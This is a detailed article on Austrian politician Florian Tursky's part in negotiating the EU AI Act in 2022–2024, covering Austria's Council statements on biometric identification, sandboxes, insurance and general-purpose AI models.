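# Florian Tursky on the EU AI Act: the 2023 negotiations and Austria's early implementation

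## The AI Act negotiations and Tursky's office

Florian Tursky is an Austrian politician of the conservative People's Party (ÖVP). From May 2022 to March 2024 he was state secretary for digitalisation and telecommunications at the Finance Ministry, in a coalition government of the ÖVP and the Greens. During that time the European Union negotiated most of its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Tursky's office led the Austrian government's work on it. He defended the Act's central idea, that duties should depend on how risky a use of AI is, and he wanted an advisory office for Austrian companies to be operating before the Act applied.

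Austria is one of 27 member states, and a state secretary is junior even in his own ministry, so it takes some care to work out how much of Austria's position came from Tursky.

### The office and its dates

Tursky took up the post on 11 May 2022, the day Margarete Schramböck left hers as minister for digital and economic affairs. He came from Tyrol, where he had been a press officer and then head of the state governor's office, according to *Florian Tursky*, his speaker biography for the Las Vegas technology fair CES.

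Austria's constitution lets a minister delegate particular tasks to a state secretary, who still answers to the minister. According to the political scientist Peter Filzmaier (2024), a state secretary is legally the minister's helper and does not belong to the government. Tursky's tasks were not public for the first months. *Betrauung des Staatssekretärs im BMF* (Arlamovsky and Schennach, 2022), a written question from the upper house of parliament, asked Finance Minister Magnus Brunner whether he had delegated any tasks to Tursky and, if so, which ones and when. Brunner (2022) replied on 6 December 2022 that he had and gave a long list of tasks, but he did not say when he had delegated them.

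The list covers digitalisation (except the ministry's own IT), the national strategies for AI and for data, telecoms and broadband. It also covers most matters concerning RTR, the company that supports Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulators and later housed the AI Service Desk. Tursky was to represent Austria on these subjects abroad, "in particular" at EU level. The list does not name the AI Act, but it follows from the other items that the Act fell to Tursky, and a cabinet colleague confirmed this a few months later.

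The Finance Ministry became legally responsible for digital policy only on 18 July 2022, according to *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a report by Austria's Court of Audit (Rechnungshof) on AI in the federal administration. Until then, Schramböck's old ministry was responsible. Tursky had already attended his first meeting of EU ministers in June.

Tursky resigned in mid-March 2024 to go into city politics in Innsbruck, where he had become the ÖVP's local leader. On 17 April, the speaker of the Nationalrat (2024) read out a letter from the Chancellor confirming that the Federal President had released Tursky at his own request. The letter does not include the exact date of his release. Nobody took over his post at the Finance Ministry. Parliament instead moved the digital brief to the Federal Chancellery from 1 May 2024, and it went to Claudia Plakolm. She had been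 the state secretary responsible for youth there since December 2021, according to the Federal Chancellery's *State Secretary Claudia Plakolm*. Karl-Arthur Arlamovsky (2024), of the liberal opposition party NEOS, complained that Plakolm had acted as if the brief were hers ever since Tursky left. A Green speaker in the Bundesrat (2024), the upper house, called the arrangement pragmatic with an election so close and thanked Tursky for his work.

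Plakolm succeeded Tursky in digital affairs, formally from May 2024. For about six weeks after he left, the brief legally remained with the Finance Ministry.

### Who else in Vienna had a say

In April 2023 Justice Minister Alma Zadić (2023), a Green and not a member of Tursky's party, told parliament that the state secretariat for digitalisation in the Finance Ministry had lead responsibility for the draft AI Act. This is the clearest statement of who was in charge. In the same answer she said that, for her ministry, the Act had to be compatible with fundamental and human rights, and that the ministry pressed for data protection law to stay intact whenever new AI rules were negotiated.

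The Climate Ministry, also run by the Greens, was responsible for technological research and wrote the national AI strategy with the digital section's civil servants. The Rechnungshof lists it as contributing to the implementation of the AI Act, with the digital section in charge. When the government adopted a package of AI measures in September 2023, the Climate and Finance Ministries both put their names to the cabinet paper, BMK and BMF's *KI-Maßnahmenpaket* (2023). Because it is a coalition text, it is decent evidence of what Tursky was willing to sign but weaker evidence of what he would have written alone.

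The digital section moved to the Finance Ministry in 2022 and to the Chancellery in 2024, taking its files and responsibilities with it. The Chancellery later told the auditors that this section had led Austria's part in negotiating the Act. Although the Chancellery was describing its own section, its account fits what Zadić had said. It also fits how such negotiations usually work, with officials going through the text article by article and politicians joining for the decisions. This evidence does not show which Austrian positions began with Tursky and which with his staff.

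### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, a year before Tursky took office. Such a law needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate and adopt laws. Parliament and the Council each settle their own position first.

The Council reached its position, called a general approach, in December 2022. In its *AT Protokollerklärung*, a statement for the minutes, Austria's government accepted the text as an overall compromise and recorded some reservations. The Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated a common text in the trilogue, which ended on 8 December 2023 after a final session of 36 hours, as AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, reported at the time.

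Tursky was not one of the trilogue negotiators. In a trilogue, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for all the governments, and in December 2023 that was Spain. The Spanish state secretary for digitalisation, Carme Artigas, presented the deal together with the Commissioner and the Parliament's two lead negotiators. Other governments had influence earlier, through the Council's position and their instructions to the presidency, and again at the end, when they could accept or reject the result.

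The member states approved the final text on 2 February 2024. Austria again added a statement, *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), about doubts on data protection and consumer law that the compromise had not fully removed. The Council formally adopted the Act in May 2024. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Tursky was in office for the general approach, the whole trilogue and the February approval. He left before the Act was formally adopted and before any of its duties applied.

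### What ChatGPT changed

Tursky had his own account of how the politics of the Act shifted. He gave it in the National Council, the lower house, on 31 January 2024, the day it voted to set up the AI Service Desk. Until about a year earlier, Tursky (2024) said, the house had hardly discussed artificial intelligence, and he had been no different. At his first Council meeting in June 2022 the AI Act was a small, general item on the agenda, and when he talked about it to the media, nobody was interested. (He called the meeting a "European Council", which is strictly the summit of heads of government. He must have meant a meeting of ministers.)

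OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people who had associated artificial intelligence with the Terminator or Knight Rider could now try it on their phones. Tursky was not entirely happy that it had taken an American technology giant to get the subject across to the public. By his account, Austrian industry had worked with AI for decades, but politicians had failed to make the public aware of what it meant for them.

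Tursky also described two complaints that Europe faced at the same time. Some people complained that Europe was regulating again while others innovated. Another group asked why nobody had regulated AI yet, now that it was arriving. Tursky answered both by saying that the EU had already been working on the Act for years.

He was a politician arguing for his own bill and recalling events from 19 months earlier. The part about the media rests on his word, but the dates support the general picture. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and the Council settled its general approach on 6 December, so the governments had negotiated almost all of their position before its release. By February 2023, Austrian deputies were sending ministers a set of 14 questions about "OpenAI tools". Zadić replied in April that generative AI, and ChatGPT in particular, had become a subject of the European negotiations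 and would presumably come up in the trilogue, which it did.

### Four levels of risk, and a fifth thing

The Act takes a risk-based approach. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for, and the duties grow with the risk. Tursky described this to parliament as a pyramid with four steps:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these uses outright. Social scoring is the usual example: rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in some unrelated part of life.
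- High risk. These systems are legal but carry heavy duties. Software that sorts job applications is one. Its provider has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and show that the system conforms to the rules before selling it.
- Limited risk. Here the main duty is openness. A chatbot has to make it clear that the user is dealing with a machine.
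- Minimal risk. Spam filters belong here, and the Act puts no special duties on them.

The same technology can fall into different risk categories depending on where it is used. *Artificial Intelligence in Austria*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that software that infers emotions from a face is illegal at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons, and counts as high-risk in other settings.

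AI can qualify as high-risk in two ways, which have different deadlines. The first is by being used in a sensitive area listed in the Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing or border control. The second is by being a safety component of a product that EU product safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a vehicle.

General-purpose AI models fit badly into this pyramid. They can do many different tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. Such a model is a component, and according to DLA Piper it becomes an "AI system" under the Act only when someone adds the missing parts, such as a user interface. ChatGPT is a system in this sense, and the GPT models underneath it are general-purpose models. Nobody can know in advance whether such a model will be used to write birthday poems or rank job applicants, so its risk can't be judged by its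 use.

The final Act therefore treats these models separately. The Rechnungshof's overview of the Act lists them in a fifth row, below the four risk levels. Providers must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation requirements are somewhat lighter for free and open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against attack and report serious incidents. In the 2023 debate, most people called general-purpose models foundation models, and how strictly to regulate them was one of the last big disputes before the deal.

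### When the duties apply

An EU regulation applies directly, without a national law to transpose it, but the AI Act's duties start in stages. An amendment in 2026, which goes by the name of the Digital Omnibus for AI, changed several of the dates. DLA Piper gives both sets:

| Rules | Date as first set | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on unacceptable uses; AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | same |
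| General-purpose models; national authorities; penalties | 2 August 2025 | same |
| Openness about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | same, but 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content |
| High-risk systems by area of use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The second row contains the deadline that matters most for Austria. By 2 August 2025 each member state had to name at least two kinds of national authority and notify the Commission. The market surveillance authority checks whether companies comply and pursues breaches, and the notifying authority approves and supervises the outside bodies that test some high-risk systems. An earlier, smaller deadline in November 2024 concerned bodies that protect fundamental rights. An advisory office such as the AI Service Desk does not meet either requirement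 for the August deadline by itself.

The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. It also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. Companies had to comply with the ban by 2 December 2026.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026) gives two reasons for changing the law that bear on the high-risk dates: the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for testing systems. Together, these delays had made compliance more laborious than legislators had expected. Austria had still not notified the Commission of its authorities, according to DLA Piper's guide, which already covers the July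 2026 amendment.

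## Regulating uses of AI, and the question of general-purpose models

In a debate on the AI Service Desk in the Federal Council, the upper house, on 15 February 2024, Tursky (2024) praised the AI Act's approach: "We don't classify the AI itself but the use case." He called this highly intelligent and rather unusual for an EU regulation. Two weeks earlier he had told the National Council much the same, adding that as far as he knew all parties shared the approach.

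Tursky did not spell out the reasoning for regulating uses, but an example can illustrate it. A program that finds patterns in text can sort customer emails or job applications. Sorting an email wrongly delays a reply, whereas an applicant whose application is sorted wrongly loses the chance of a job and probably never learns why. A single law for all text-sorting software would be too strict for email or too lax for hiring.

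He also wanted politicians to look at the opportunities of AI first, without losing sight of the risks. His reasons were mostly economic. In his view, Europe was squeezed between China and India on one side and the United States on the other, and it needed AI for its industry, research and medicine. He had held this view since at least July 2023, when he assured the Federal Council that he had no plan to ban AI in Austria and that schools needed it too (Tursky, 2023).

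In another speech that same day, Tursky (2023) compared AI with genetic engineering, saying that Europe had once again reached a point where it had to permit some things and forbid others. He returned to the comparison in January 2024. It works for human cloning, which many European countries ban while allowing most other genetic research. It works less well for crops, because EU law covers genetically modified plants based on the technique that produced them and requires authorisation to market them, whatever their purpose. Tursky praised the AI Act for avoiding this kind of regulation, which targets a technology rather than its uses.

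The limits came from "digital humanism", a school of thought with a strong base in Vienna, which holds that technology should serve people. In Tursky's version, the rules for living together in the analogue world, including the legal ones, must not get lost in the digital one. He mentioned workers' rights, deepfakes, fake news and cybercrime. The principle is too vague for a legislator to use in deciding whether to ban a use, restrict it or leave it alone, so his examples matter more.

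### Social scoring, hiring and insurance

His usual example of a practice to ban was social scoring, because it did not fit the European view of what a human being is. Banning it was never very controversial. The Commission's 2021 proposal already banned social scoring by public authorities, and the final Act extends the ban to private companies.

Tursky's examples of high-risk uses were hiring and insurance. He always said he did not want companies to use AI "without restriction" in these areas. He wasn't asking for a ban, and the Act doesn't contain one. In July 2023, though, he overstated the restriction when he told the Federal Council that certain highly critical systems would need official approval and that the AI Act provided for this. The Act does not require such approval for hiring and insurance software. Providers check their own systems against the requirements and declare that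 they conform.

In the same speech, Tursky wanted a label on every form of AI, not only on AI that the state provides. This fits poorly with classifying AI by its use, since a spam filter would need a label as much as a chatbot. By February 2024 he described a narrower duty to tell citizens when they were dealing with an AI, which is closer to what the Act requires.

### Did Tursky bring in insurance?

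Tursky told the Federal Council in February 2024 that insurance was "a point that I brought in". One can partly check this claim against the successive drafts of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses.

| Text | Insurance on the high-risk list | Tursky in office? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | No |
| Council draft under the Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Setting premiums, underwriting and assessing claims | No |
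| Council's general approach, December 2022 | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals, in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Parliament's position, June 2023 | Decisions on who is eligible for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Trilogue deal, December 2023, and final Act | Risk assessment and pricing for individuals, in life and health insurance | Yes, at the time of the deal |

The first two rows show that insurance was missing from the original proposal and that governments in the Council added it. But they had it in a draft more than five months before Tursky became state secretary, so he can't have brought it in, if that means being the first to propose it.

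Tursky may still have influenced the insurance entry. The Council revised the list during 2022 and made that entry much narrower. Tursky became state secretary that May, so he could have argued for keeping insurance on the list while others wanted it removed. The drafts don't show which government requested which line, and Tursky offered no date or document.

Tursky's own wording also changed. In July 2023 he said only that he did not want unrestricted AI in insurance. In January 2024 he said he had fought for the limits in insurance and hiring, "not to everyone's delight". (The official transcript has "AR processes", almost certainly a slip for HR.) Two weeks later he said he had brought insurance in. "Fought for" is the most believable of the three descriptions of his role. It also suits hiring, which had been on the list since 2021 and so could only have needed defending.

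The list also covers only part of the insurance business. It leaves out software that prices car or household policies and software that decides whether to pay a claim. The duties for the life and health insurers' systems it does cover start only in December 2027.

### Models without a fixed use

All of Tursky's examples have a fixed use, and general-purpose models don't.

A small firm in Graz might build a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a large American language model. Under a law that regulates only uses of AI, the firm would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to check the quality of the data and document how the system works. But it wouldn't have seen the training data and couldn't retrain the model. The model's developer could do both, but would have no duties because the model isn't built for a particular use.

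Legislators have two crude options. They can treat every general-purpose model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, but then the developer carries heavy duties for a model that people mostly use for harmless tasks, such as writing birthday poems. Or they can let the developer forbid high-risk uses in its instructions, but then the firm in Graz again has to comply without the developer's help.

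Under the Council's general approach of December 2022, general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission had specified how they would apply. Developers could avoid these requirements by excluding such uses. The conservative CDU/CSU group in the German Bundestag later said in a motion that this approach left generative AI largely out of the Act, pending an impact assessment and a consultation.

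Some harms also arise outside the listed uses. For example, someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack will not carry out a conformity assessment.

### The dispute of 2023

By the spring of 2023 the Council's answer looked dated. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that the previous autumn governments had thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT, but he guessed that quite a few had since changed their minds. Proposals by then ranged from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it its own status, according to Catelijne Muller, who gave evidence to a Bundestag hearing on generative AI that May.

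Others who gave evidence to the hearing were divided. Germany's cybersecurity office, BSI (2023), wanted the rules for generative AI to depend on risk and application, which is Tursky's principle. By contrast, Natali Helberger (2023), in *Antworten zu dem Fragenkatalog in Vorbereitung der öffentlichen Anhörung*, praised the Parliament's work on rules for the models themselves.

The Parliament adopted those rules as part of its position on 14 June 2023. Article 28b, which Taylor Wessing's *Konsolidierte Fassung der KI-Verordnung (EP-Vorschlag)* (2023) gives in German, would have placed duties on the developer of any foundation model before release, whatever people went on to do with it. The developer had to:

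- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with independent experts involved;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- test the model for performance, predictability and security;
- give the companies building on it enough documentation to meet their own duties;
- enter the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

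So the Council and the Parliament entered the trilogue with different concepts as well as different rules. The German government explained in an answer to the Bundestag that the Council dealt with generative AI under "general purpose AI" and the Parliament mainly under "foundation models".

The negotiators moved towards a two-tier scheme in which all developers would have some duties and developers of the most powerful models would have more. On 17 November, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported a letter from the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, opposing the two tiers. Within days, a joint paper by the German, French and Italian governments became public.

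The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They argued that the Act regulates the application of AI and not the technology, because the risks lie in the application. Developers would publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits. There would be no sanctions at first, so the "mandatory" codes would have had little force at first. Critics attributed the governments' paper to pressure from Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, which were both building such models.

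A good deal of opposition followed. Germany's data protection authorities came out against taking foundation models out of the Act, as Table.Media's *German data protection authorities call for regulation of basic model* (2023) reported on 30 November. In Vienna the Digital Humanism Initiative collected signatures for the line of the Commission and the Parliament. Its appeal, which the Technical University's AI centre published as TU Wien CAIML's *Public Statement on the EU AI Act*, argued that self-regulation had already failed with social media and would fail with AI for the same reasons. Tursky had borrowed his limits from digital humanism, and here some of its best-known advocates in his own capital were saying that rules on uses would not be enough. (This tells us about them. He may have disagreed.)

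### Two tiers and a threshold

The German AI Association (2023) reported that by the end of November the Commission had proposed a compromise between the three governments and the Parliament. The Spanish presidency made its own proposal on 28 November. On 7 December, while the final session was still running, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a briefing by the German Science Media Center (2023) he was pleased that the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models, probably based on the Spanish text.

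The deal kept the two tiers, with basic duties for every general-purpose model and further duties for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission notes that the relief for free and open-source models does not apply to those with systemic risk.

The text that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 13 March 2024 decides which models belong in the upper tier by how much computation went into training them. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that the model has the capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the upper tier, and it can change the threshold.

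One big advantage of computation as a criterion is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation, so a model below the threshold today can match one that was above it two years ago. The threshold also classifies the AI itself, regardless of what anyone does with it.

### Is regulating the use enough?

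Bitkom, the German digital industry association, thought the deal had gone badly wrong and complained the next morning that the rules on generative AI went too far and reached deep into the technology (Bitkom, 2023). It had argued in an earlier paper that the Act should keep to its risk-based approach for generative AI too. Bitkom warned that treating all general-purpose AI as high-risk would drive the industry out of the EU, and it opposed making the developers of foundation models liable for whatever others built on them.

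Early in 2023, legal scholars made a better argument than the one about driving companies away. They said the law should concentrate on concrete high-risk applications, not on the pre-trained model. If duties are supposed to grow with risk, and risk comes from use, then imposing duties on a model that nobody uses for anything risky contradicts the law's own principle. Such duties also make developers guess at a vast range of possible uses, and make small developers pay for precautions that most of their customers don't need. The scholars still supported duties on transparency and risk management for developers, and thought non-discrimination rules might apply to developers as well.

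The firm in Graz illustrates the first problem with regulating only uses. Duties work only if they fall on whoever can carry them out, and for training data and basic safety testing that is the developer. A flaw in a widely used model also turns up in thousands of products at once, and fixing it at the source takes less work than having every customer discover it separately. Regulating only uses also relies on users to comply, and people who misuse a model have no intention of doing so.

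The second case seems stronger, though it doesn't justify everything in the Parliament's list. The basic duties are easiest to defend as a way to get information to the companies that need it, which supports use-based regulation. The upper tier is harder to reconcile with the original idea because it assumes that some models are dangerous enough to need precautions before anyone has chosen a use for them. One can call that risk-based, but it is a different kind of risk from the one in Tursky's pyramid. His principle works well for hiring and insurance, where the harm comes from a particular decision about a particular person, but much less well where there is no such decision.

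### What Tursky said about general-purpose models

Tursky's clearest intervention on generative AI came in April 2023, just after the Chinese internet regulator announced that the output of generative AI would have to comply with socialist core values. Visser's *End of disposable e-cigarettes + Norway's energy crisis + Scrums and tackles* carried a Reuters report of his response. Tursky said that if China went ahead, Europe would have to exclude AI systems created there from its market, and that "AI must not follow a state-imposed ideology." He urged the Commission to finish the AI Act quickly, saying Europe could not wait until early 2025.

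Such a ban is hard to reconcile with classifying AI by its use, because it would apply to a Chinese chatbot based on who built it and under what orders, even if an Austrian only used it to translate menus. The idea was a quick reaction to draft rules in another country, so one shouldn't draw broad conclusions from it. But it shows that Tursky could see a danger in a model's content regardless of its application, and that he was ready to act on it. It doesn't indicate what duties he would have put on developers in general.

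BMK and BMF repeated part of this argument in their September cabinet paper. They wrote that recent progress in generative AI showed that AI needed regulation, and that Europe could not wait until early 2025 because countless algorithms would otherwise reach the market without anyone knowing their content and orientation. The overlap with Tursky's April remarks makes it likely that his office supplied the passage, but it is a statement by the whole government. It doesn't specify whether the regulation should apply to models or to their uses.

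Tursky made no statement on the dispute of November 2023 in any of five speeches he gave to parliament between July 2023 and February 2024. The most obvious occasion was 21 November, a few days after the three-country paper. Tursky (2023) mentioned the intense debate about ChatGPT and generative AI, and said that the EU would pass the Act earlier thanks in part to Austrian pressure, but didn't mention the paper. The omission means little, because this was a budget debate and he also had to cover microchips, broadband and digital driving licences. He may have taken a side in an interview, a press release or Council meetings.

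Tursky's statement in February 2024 described a text that the negotiators had already settled, so it would be a mistake to read a position into it. The three governments had used almost the same words, that the Act should regulate the application and not the technology, but they were arguing about what the Act should become. Tursky's description left out the chapter on general-purpose models, where the Act does classify the AI itself. Austria had approved that chapter along with the rest of the text less than two weeks before he spoke.

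## Austria's stance in the Council

Austria voted for the AI Act all three times the governments decided on it, in December 2022, February 2024 and May 2024. Each time it also attached a statement to the minutes listing its objections. Governments use such statements to record what they would have preferred, but the statements don't change the vote or the law.

### The meeting of December 2022

Tursky represented Austria on 6 December 2022, when the ministers approved the general approach. The Council of the EU's draft minutes, *Entwurf eines Protokolls* (2023), record a unanimous vote. According to the Finance Ministry's (BMF) report to the cabinet, *Rat TTE (Telekom) am 6. Dezember 2022 in Brüssel* (2023), he particularly supported the ban on social scoring, the inclusion of health and life insurance on the high-risk list, and sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under an authority's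 supervision.

This is the best evidence for Tursky's later claims about insurance. He did argue for that entry in the Council, although it had been in the drafts for about a year by then. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen (2022), two members of the Dutch government, reported in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022* that a few governments had raised the boundaries of high-risk areas "such as insurance" as a point for the trilogue. Austria may have been one of them.

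According to the BMF, Austria was also among the countries that praised the balance between fundamental rights and innovation. Yet its written statement, *Protokollerklärung anlässlich der Allgemeinen Ausrichtung*, lists twelve points on which Austria considered that balance wrong.

The longest-running dispute was about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually by matching their faces against a database. The Council's text banned this only for the police and only in real time. Companies and other public authorities could still use it, and the police could still search stored footage, as AlgorithmWatch complained in a text published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*. The police also had a long list of exceptions, and according to heise online's *AI Regulation*,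 the governments had added one for identifying a person who refuses to give a name at an identity check or can't prove it. Austria wanted a ban for all purposes, with exceptions only in specific cases where the use was in the public interest, proportionate and subject to strict safeguards.

Austria wanted the same for emotion recognition and for biometric categorisation, which uses physical features to sort people into groups, such as ethnic groups. The draft mainly imposed transparency requirements on both, which Austria considered too weak.

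Austria also wanted people to be told, for every AI-based decision about them, what role the AI played, how it works, which parameters were decisive and what data went in. It gave a credit rating as an example. The Netherlands had asked only that people be notified about high-risk AI, and had failed to get even that into the Council's text. Austria's proposal would have covered even trivial decisions, which is a departure from the risk-based approach. It would also have been easy to meet for a simple scorecard but very hard for a neural network.

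Austria also proposed adding a ninth area to the high-risk list, for AI used by vulnerable groups or in situations that make people vulnerable. The Commission can add uses to the list only within the eight existing areas, and consumer products such as connected products and virtual assistants may fit none of them. The ninth area would have covered a talking toy, but it was so broad that it could have covered many other uses too.

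Austria also feared that the Act might displace data protection rules, because the text didn't clarify how the two related. It wanted consumer organisations to be able to bring collective lawsuits over breaches of the Act under the EU directive on representative actions.

The remaining six points were all about sandboxes, which Tursky had just praised. Austria objected that:

- involving data protection authorities was optional;
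- participants were exempt from fines, although the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no such exemption;
- the draft instructed independent data protection authorities to be flexible in the interest of innovation;
- companies could reuse personal data that someone had collected for an unrelated purpose, including sensitive data such as health records;
- nothing limited the amount or type of data;
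- there was no maximum storage period.

Austria had suggested leaving the permission to separate laws for each sector instead, which could name the typical sources and types of data. Tursky's speech and the statement don't contradict each other, since one can support sandboxes and still object to these rules. But half of Austria's written objections concerned sandboxes, which Tursky had singled out for praise.

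### What was left in 2024

Austria made its second statement, the *Protokollerklärung anlässlich der Beschlussfassung*, at the vote of 2 February 2024. Seven of its eight points continue objections from 2022, with biometric identification now split into two points. The table compares the earlier demands with the final Act.

| Austria's demand in December 2022 | Final Act | Repeated in 2024? |
|---|---|---|
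| Make clear that data protection law still applies | Yes | No |
| Ban biometric identification for all purposes, with narrow exceptions | Ban only on real-time use by police in public spaces, with exceptions | Yes, but only for police use |
| Ban biometric categorisation and emotion recognition in principle | Partial bans; most other uses are high-risk | Yes |
| Explain AI's part in every decision | Right to an explanation for significant decisions, for most listed high-risk uses | No |
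| Allow the Commission to add consumer products outside the eight areas | No | Yes |
| Collective lawsuits by consumer organisations | Yes | No |
| Sandboxes: compulsory role for data protection authorities | Yes, where personal data are involved | No |
| Sandboxes: no exemption from data protection fines | Exemption remains, under conditions | Yes |
| Sandboxes: no instruction to be flexible | Authorities must still use their discretion to support innovation, within the law | No |
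| Sandboxes: no general permission to reuse personal data | Permission remains, under conditions | Yes |
| Sandboxes: limit the data to what is necessary | Conditions on necessity, which Austria thought inadequate | Yes |
| Sandboxes: maximum storage period | No fixed maximum, but a duty to delete | No |

Austria got what it wanted on collective lawsuits. The Act's full title in the Council of the EU's *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2024) includes the directive on representative actions among the laws that the Act amends. Austria also got the clarification on data protection law and the role for data protection authorities, and about half of what it wanted on explanations. It seems to have dropped its points about flexibility and storage. This doesn't prove that Austria's pressure caused the changes, since the Parliament also wanted several of them.

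Austria acknowledged that the negotiators had added important safeguards, but it still considered the exceptions for real-time biometric identification too wide. In its view, they allowed a disproportionate interference with fundamental rights. It added that identification after the event, which means searching stored footage, should also have been banned in principle rather than classified as high-risk. Austria called this an equally serious intrusion, and there is a good argument for that view, because with enough recordings the police can reconstruct where someone went for weeks, including to a demonstration or a doctor.

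Austria's complaint about categorisation and emotion recognition is less fair to the final text. Austria wrote that classifying these systems as high-risk did not reflect how dangerous they were, but it didn't mention that the Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools. The Act also bans biometric categorisation that infers sensitive traits such as religious beliefs or sexual orientation, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted AI Act including data protection measures for high-risk AI systems* notes. Austria also called the permission to reuse data in sandboxes "blanket", although the Act allows it only for certain projects in the public interest and only where anonymised or synthetic data isn't enough.

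Austria also raised a new point that does not fit easily with the others. It questioned whether a law that regulates a market should set the limits of police work at all, because the needs and risks in law enforcement are so different from those in business. This argument could support either stricter rules for the police or leaving them out of the Act.

### No objection on general-purpose models

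Austria did not object to the rules on general-purpose models in either statement. This is unsurprising for the 2022 statement, because the Council had postponed most of the question. But by February 2024 the Act had a chapter on such models, which France and Germany had contested until the last days of the negotiations.

Unlike Austria, France addressed the subject in its own statement. According to the Council of the EU's *Entwurf eines Protokolls* (2024), the minutes of the May meeting, France asked for a template for the summaries of training data that would protect trade secrets while helping copyright holders. It also wanted the method for classifying general-purpose models to keep up with technical progress.

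That suggests Austria could accept the chapter, but it is weak evidence of enthusiasm. The statement covers only concerns about data protection, consumer law and policing, so Austria might have raised a reservation about industrial policy elsewhere. It came closest to the subject in its example of virtual assistants, where it wanted a way to put a consumer product on the high-risk list but made no demands on the developer of the underlying model.

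### The governments' wish list

Most of the governments' collective demands on biometrics went in the opposite direction from Austria's. In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published in December 2023 a text that the Council had put to the Parliament during the final trilogue. Henning reported that the negotiators seemed to have agreed on foundation models early in the session and were having more trouble with the bans and the exceptions for security forces.

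The Council wanted to let the authorities categorise people by race, political opinion, religion or sexual orientation if these characteristics were directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The draft's examples are religiously and politically motivated crimes. The Council wanted to ban emotion recognition only at work and in education. It wanted to classify identification after the event as high-risk and require that the authorities be notified, while the Parliament demanded a judge's permission.

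Police were to be allowed to use real-time identification to find victims of abduction and trafficking, prevent serious threats and track down suspects. The Council limited the tracking of suspects to 19 kinds of crime, from terrorism and murder to arson, computer crime and trafficking in cultural goods, and the suspected offence had to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge had to approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police could start without approval, but they had to request it within 48 hours.

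The governments got much of what they wanted. The final Act adopts their position on emotion recognition and allows real-time identification, though for a slightly shorter list of crimes. They did not get a general permission to categorise people by sensitive traits, and they had to accept more limits on searching stored footage than they had proposed.

On these questions Austria was closer to the Parliament than to the Council's negotiating text. Germany was also moving, with some qualifications, towards the Parliament's stricter line by early 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*. The wish list doesn't show which government asked for what, or whether Austria resisted any of it in private. A government can record an objection in the minutes without having pressed it hard in the negotiations.

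The objection also had little downside for Austria. Under the Act, each country decides whether to allow its police to use real-time identification at all, so Austria can keep the ban it wanted at home by not passing a law to permit it. The digital rights group epicenter.works has since quoted Austria's statement in *Keine Echtzeit-Überwachung durch KI im öffentlichen Raum*, a paper against real-time AI surveillance in public places.

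### Two votes and one resignation

The member states' ambassadors in Brussels approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, so Austria voted yes. Tursky was still in office, but an ambassador cast Austria's vote. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU: Member states unanimously approve AI Act*, reported that the result had been uncertain until that week, that France was still resisting parts of the deal, and that Germany's digital minister gave up his opposition only after finding himself isolated in his own government.

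The ministers adopted the Act on 21 May, again unanimously, according to Open Future's *Council approves the AI Act*. The Act was on the part of the agenda that the Council normally approves without discussion. Austria attached its February statement again, with updated article numbers. That statement dates from Tursky's time in office, but the version in the official minutes of the adoption was submitted about two months after he left, when Plakolm had the digital brief.

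### Tursky's speeches and the objections

Tursky (2024) praised the Act in the National Council two days before the February vote and in the Federal Council thirteen days after it. He did not mention biometric identification, emotion recognition or Austria's reservations in either speech. His example of something Europe should not allow was social scoring, on which everyone agreed. Police cameras that recognise faces would have been a more topical example, because his own government had just objected to them in writing.

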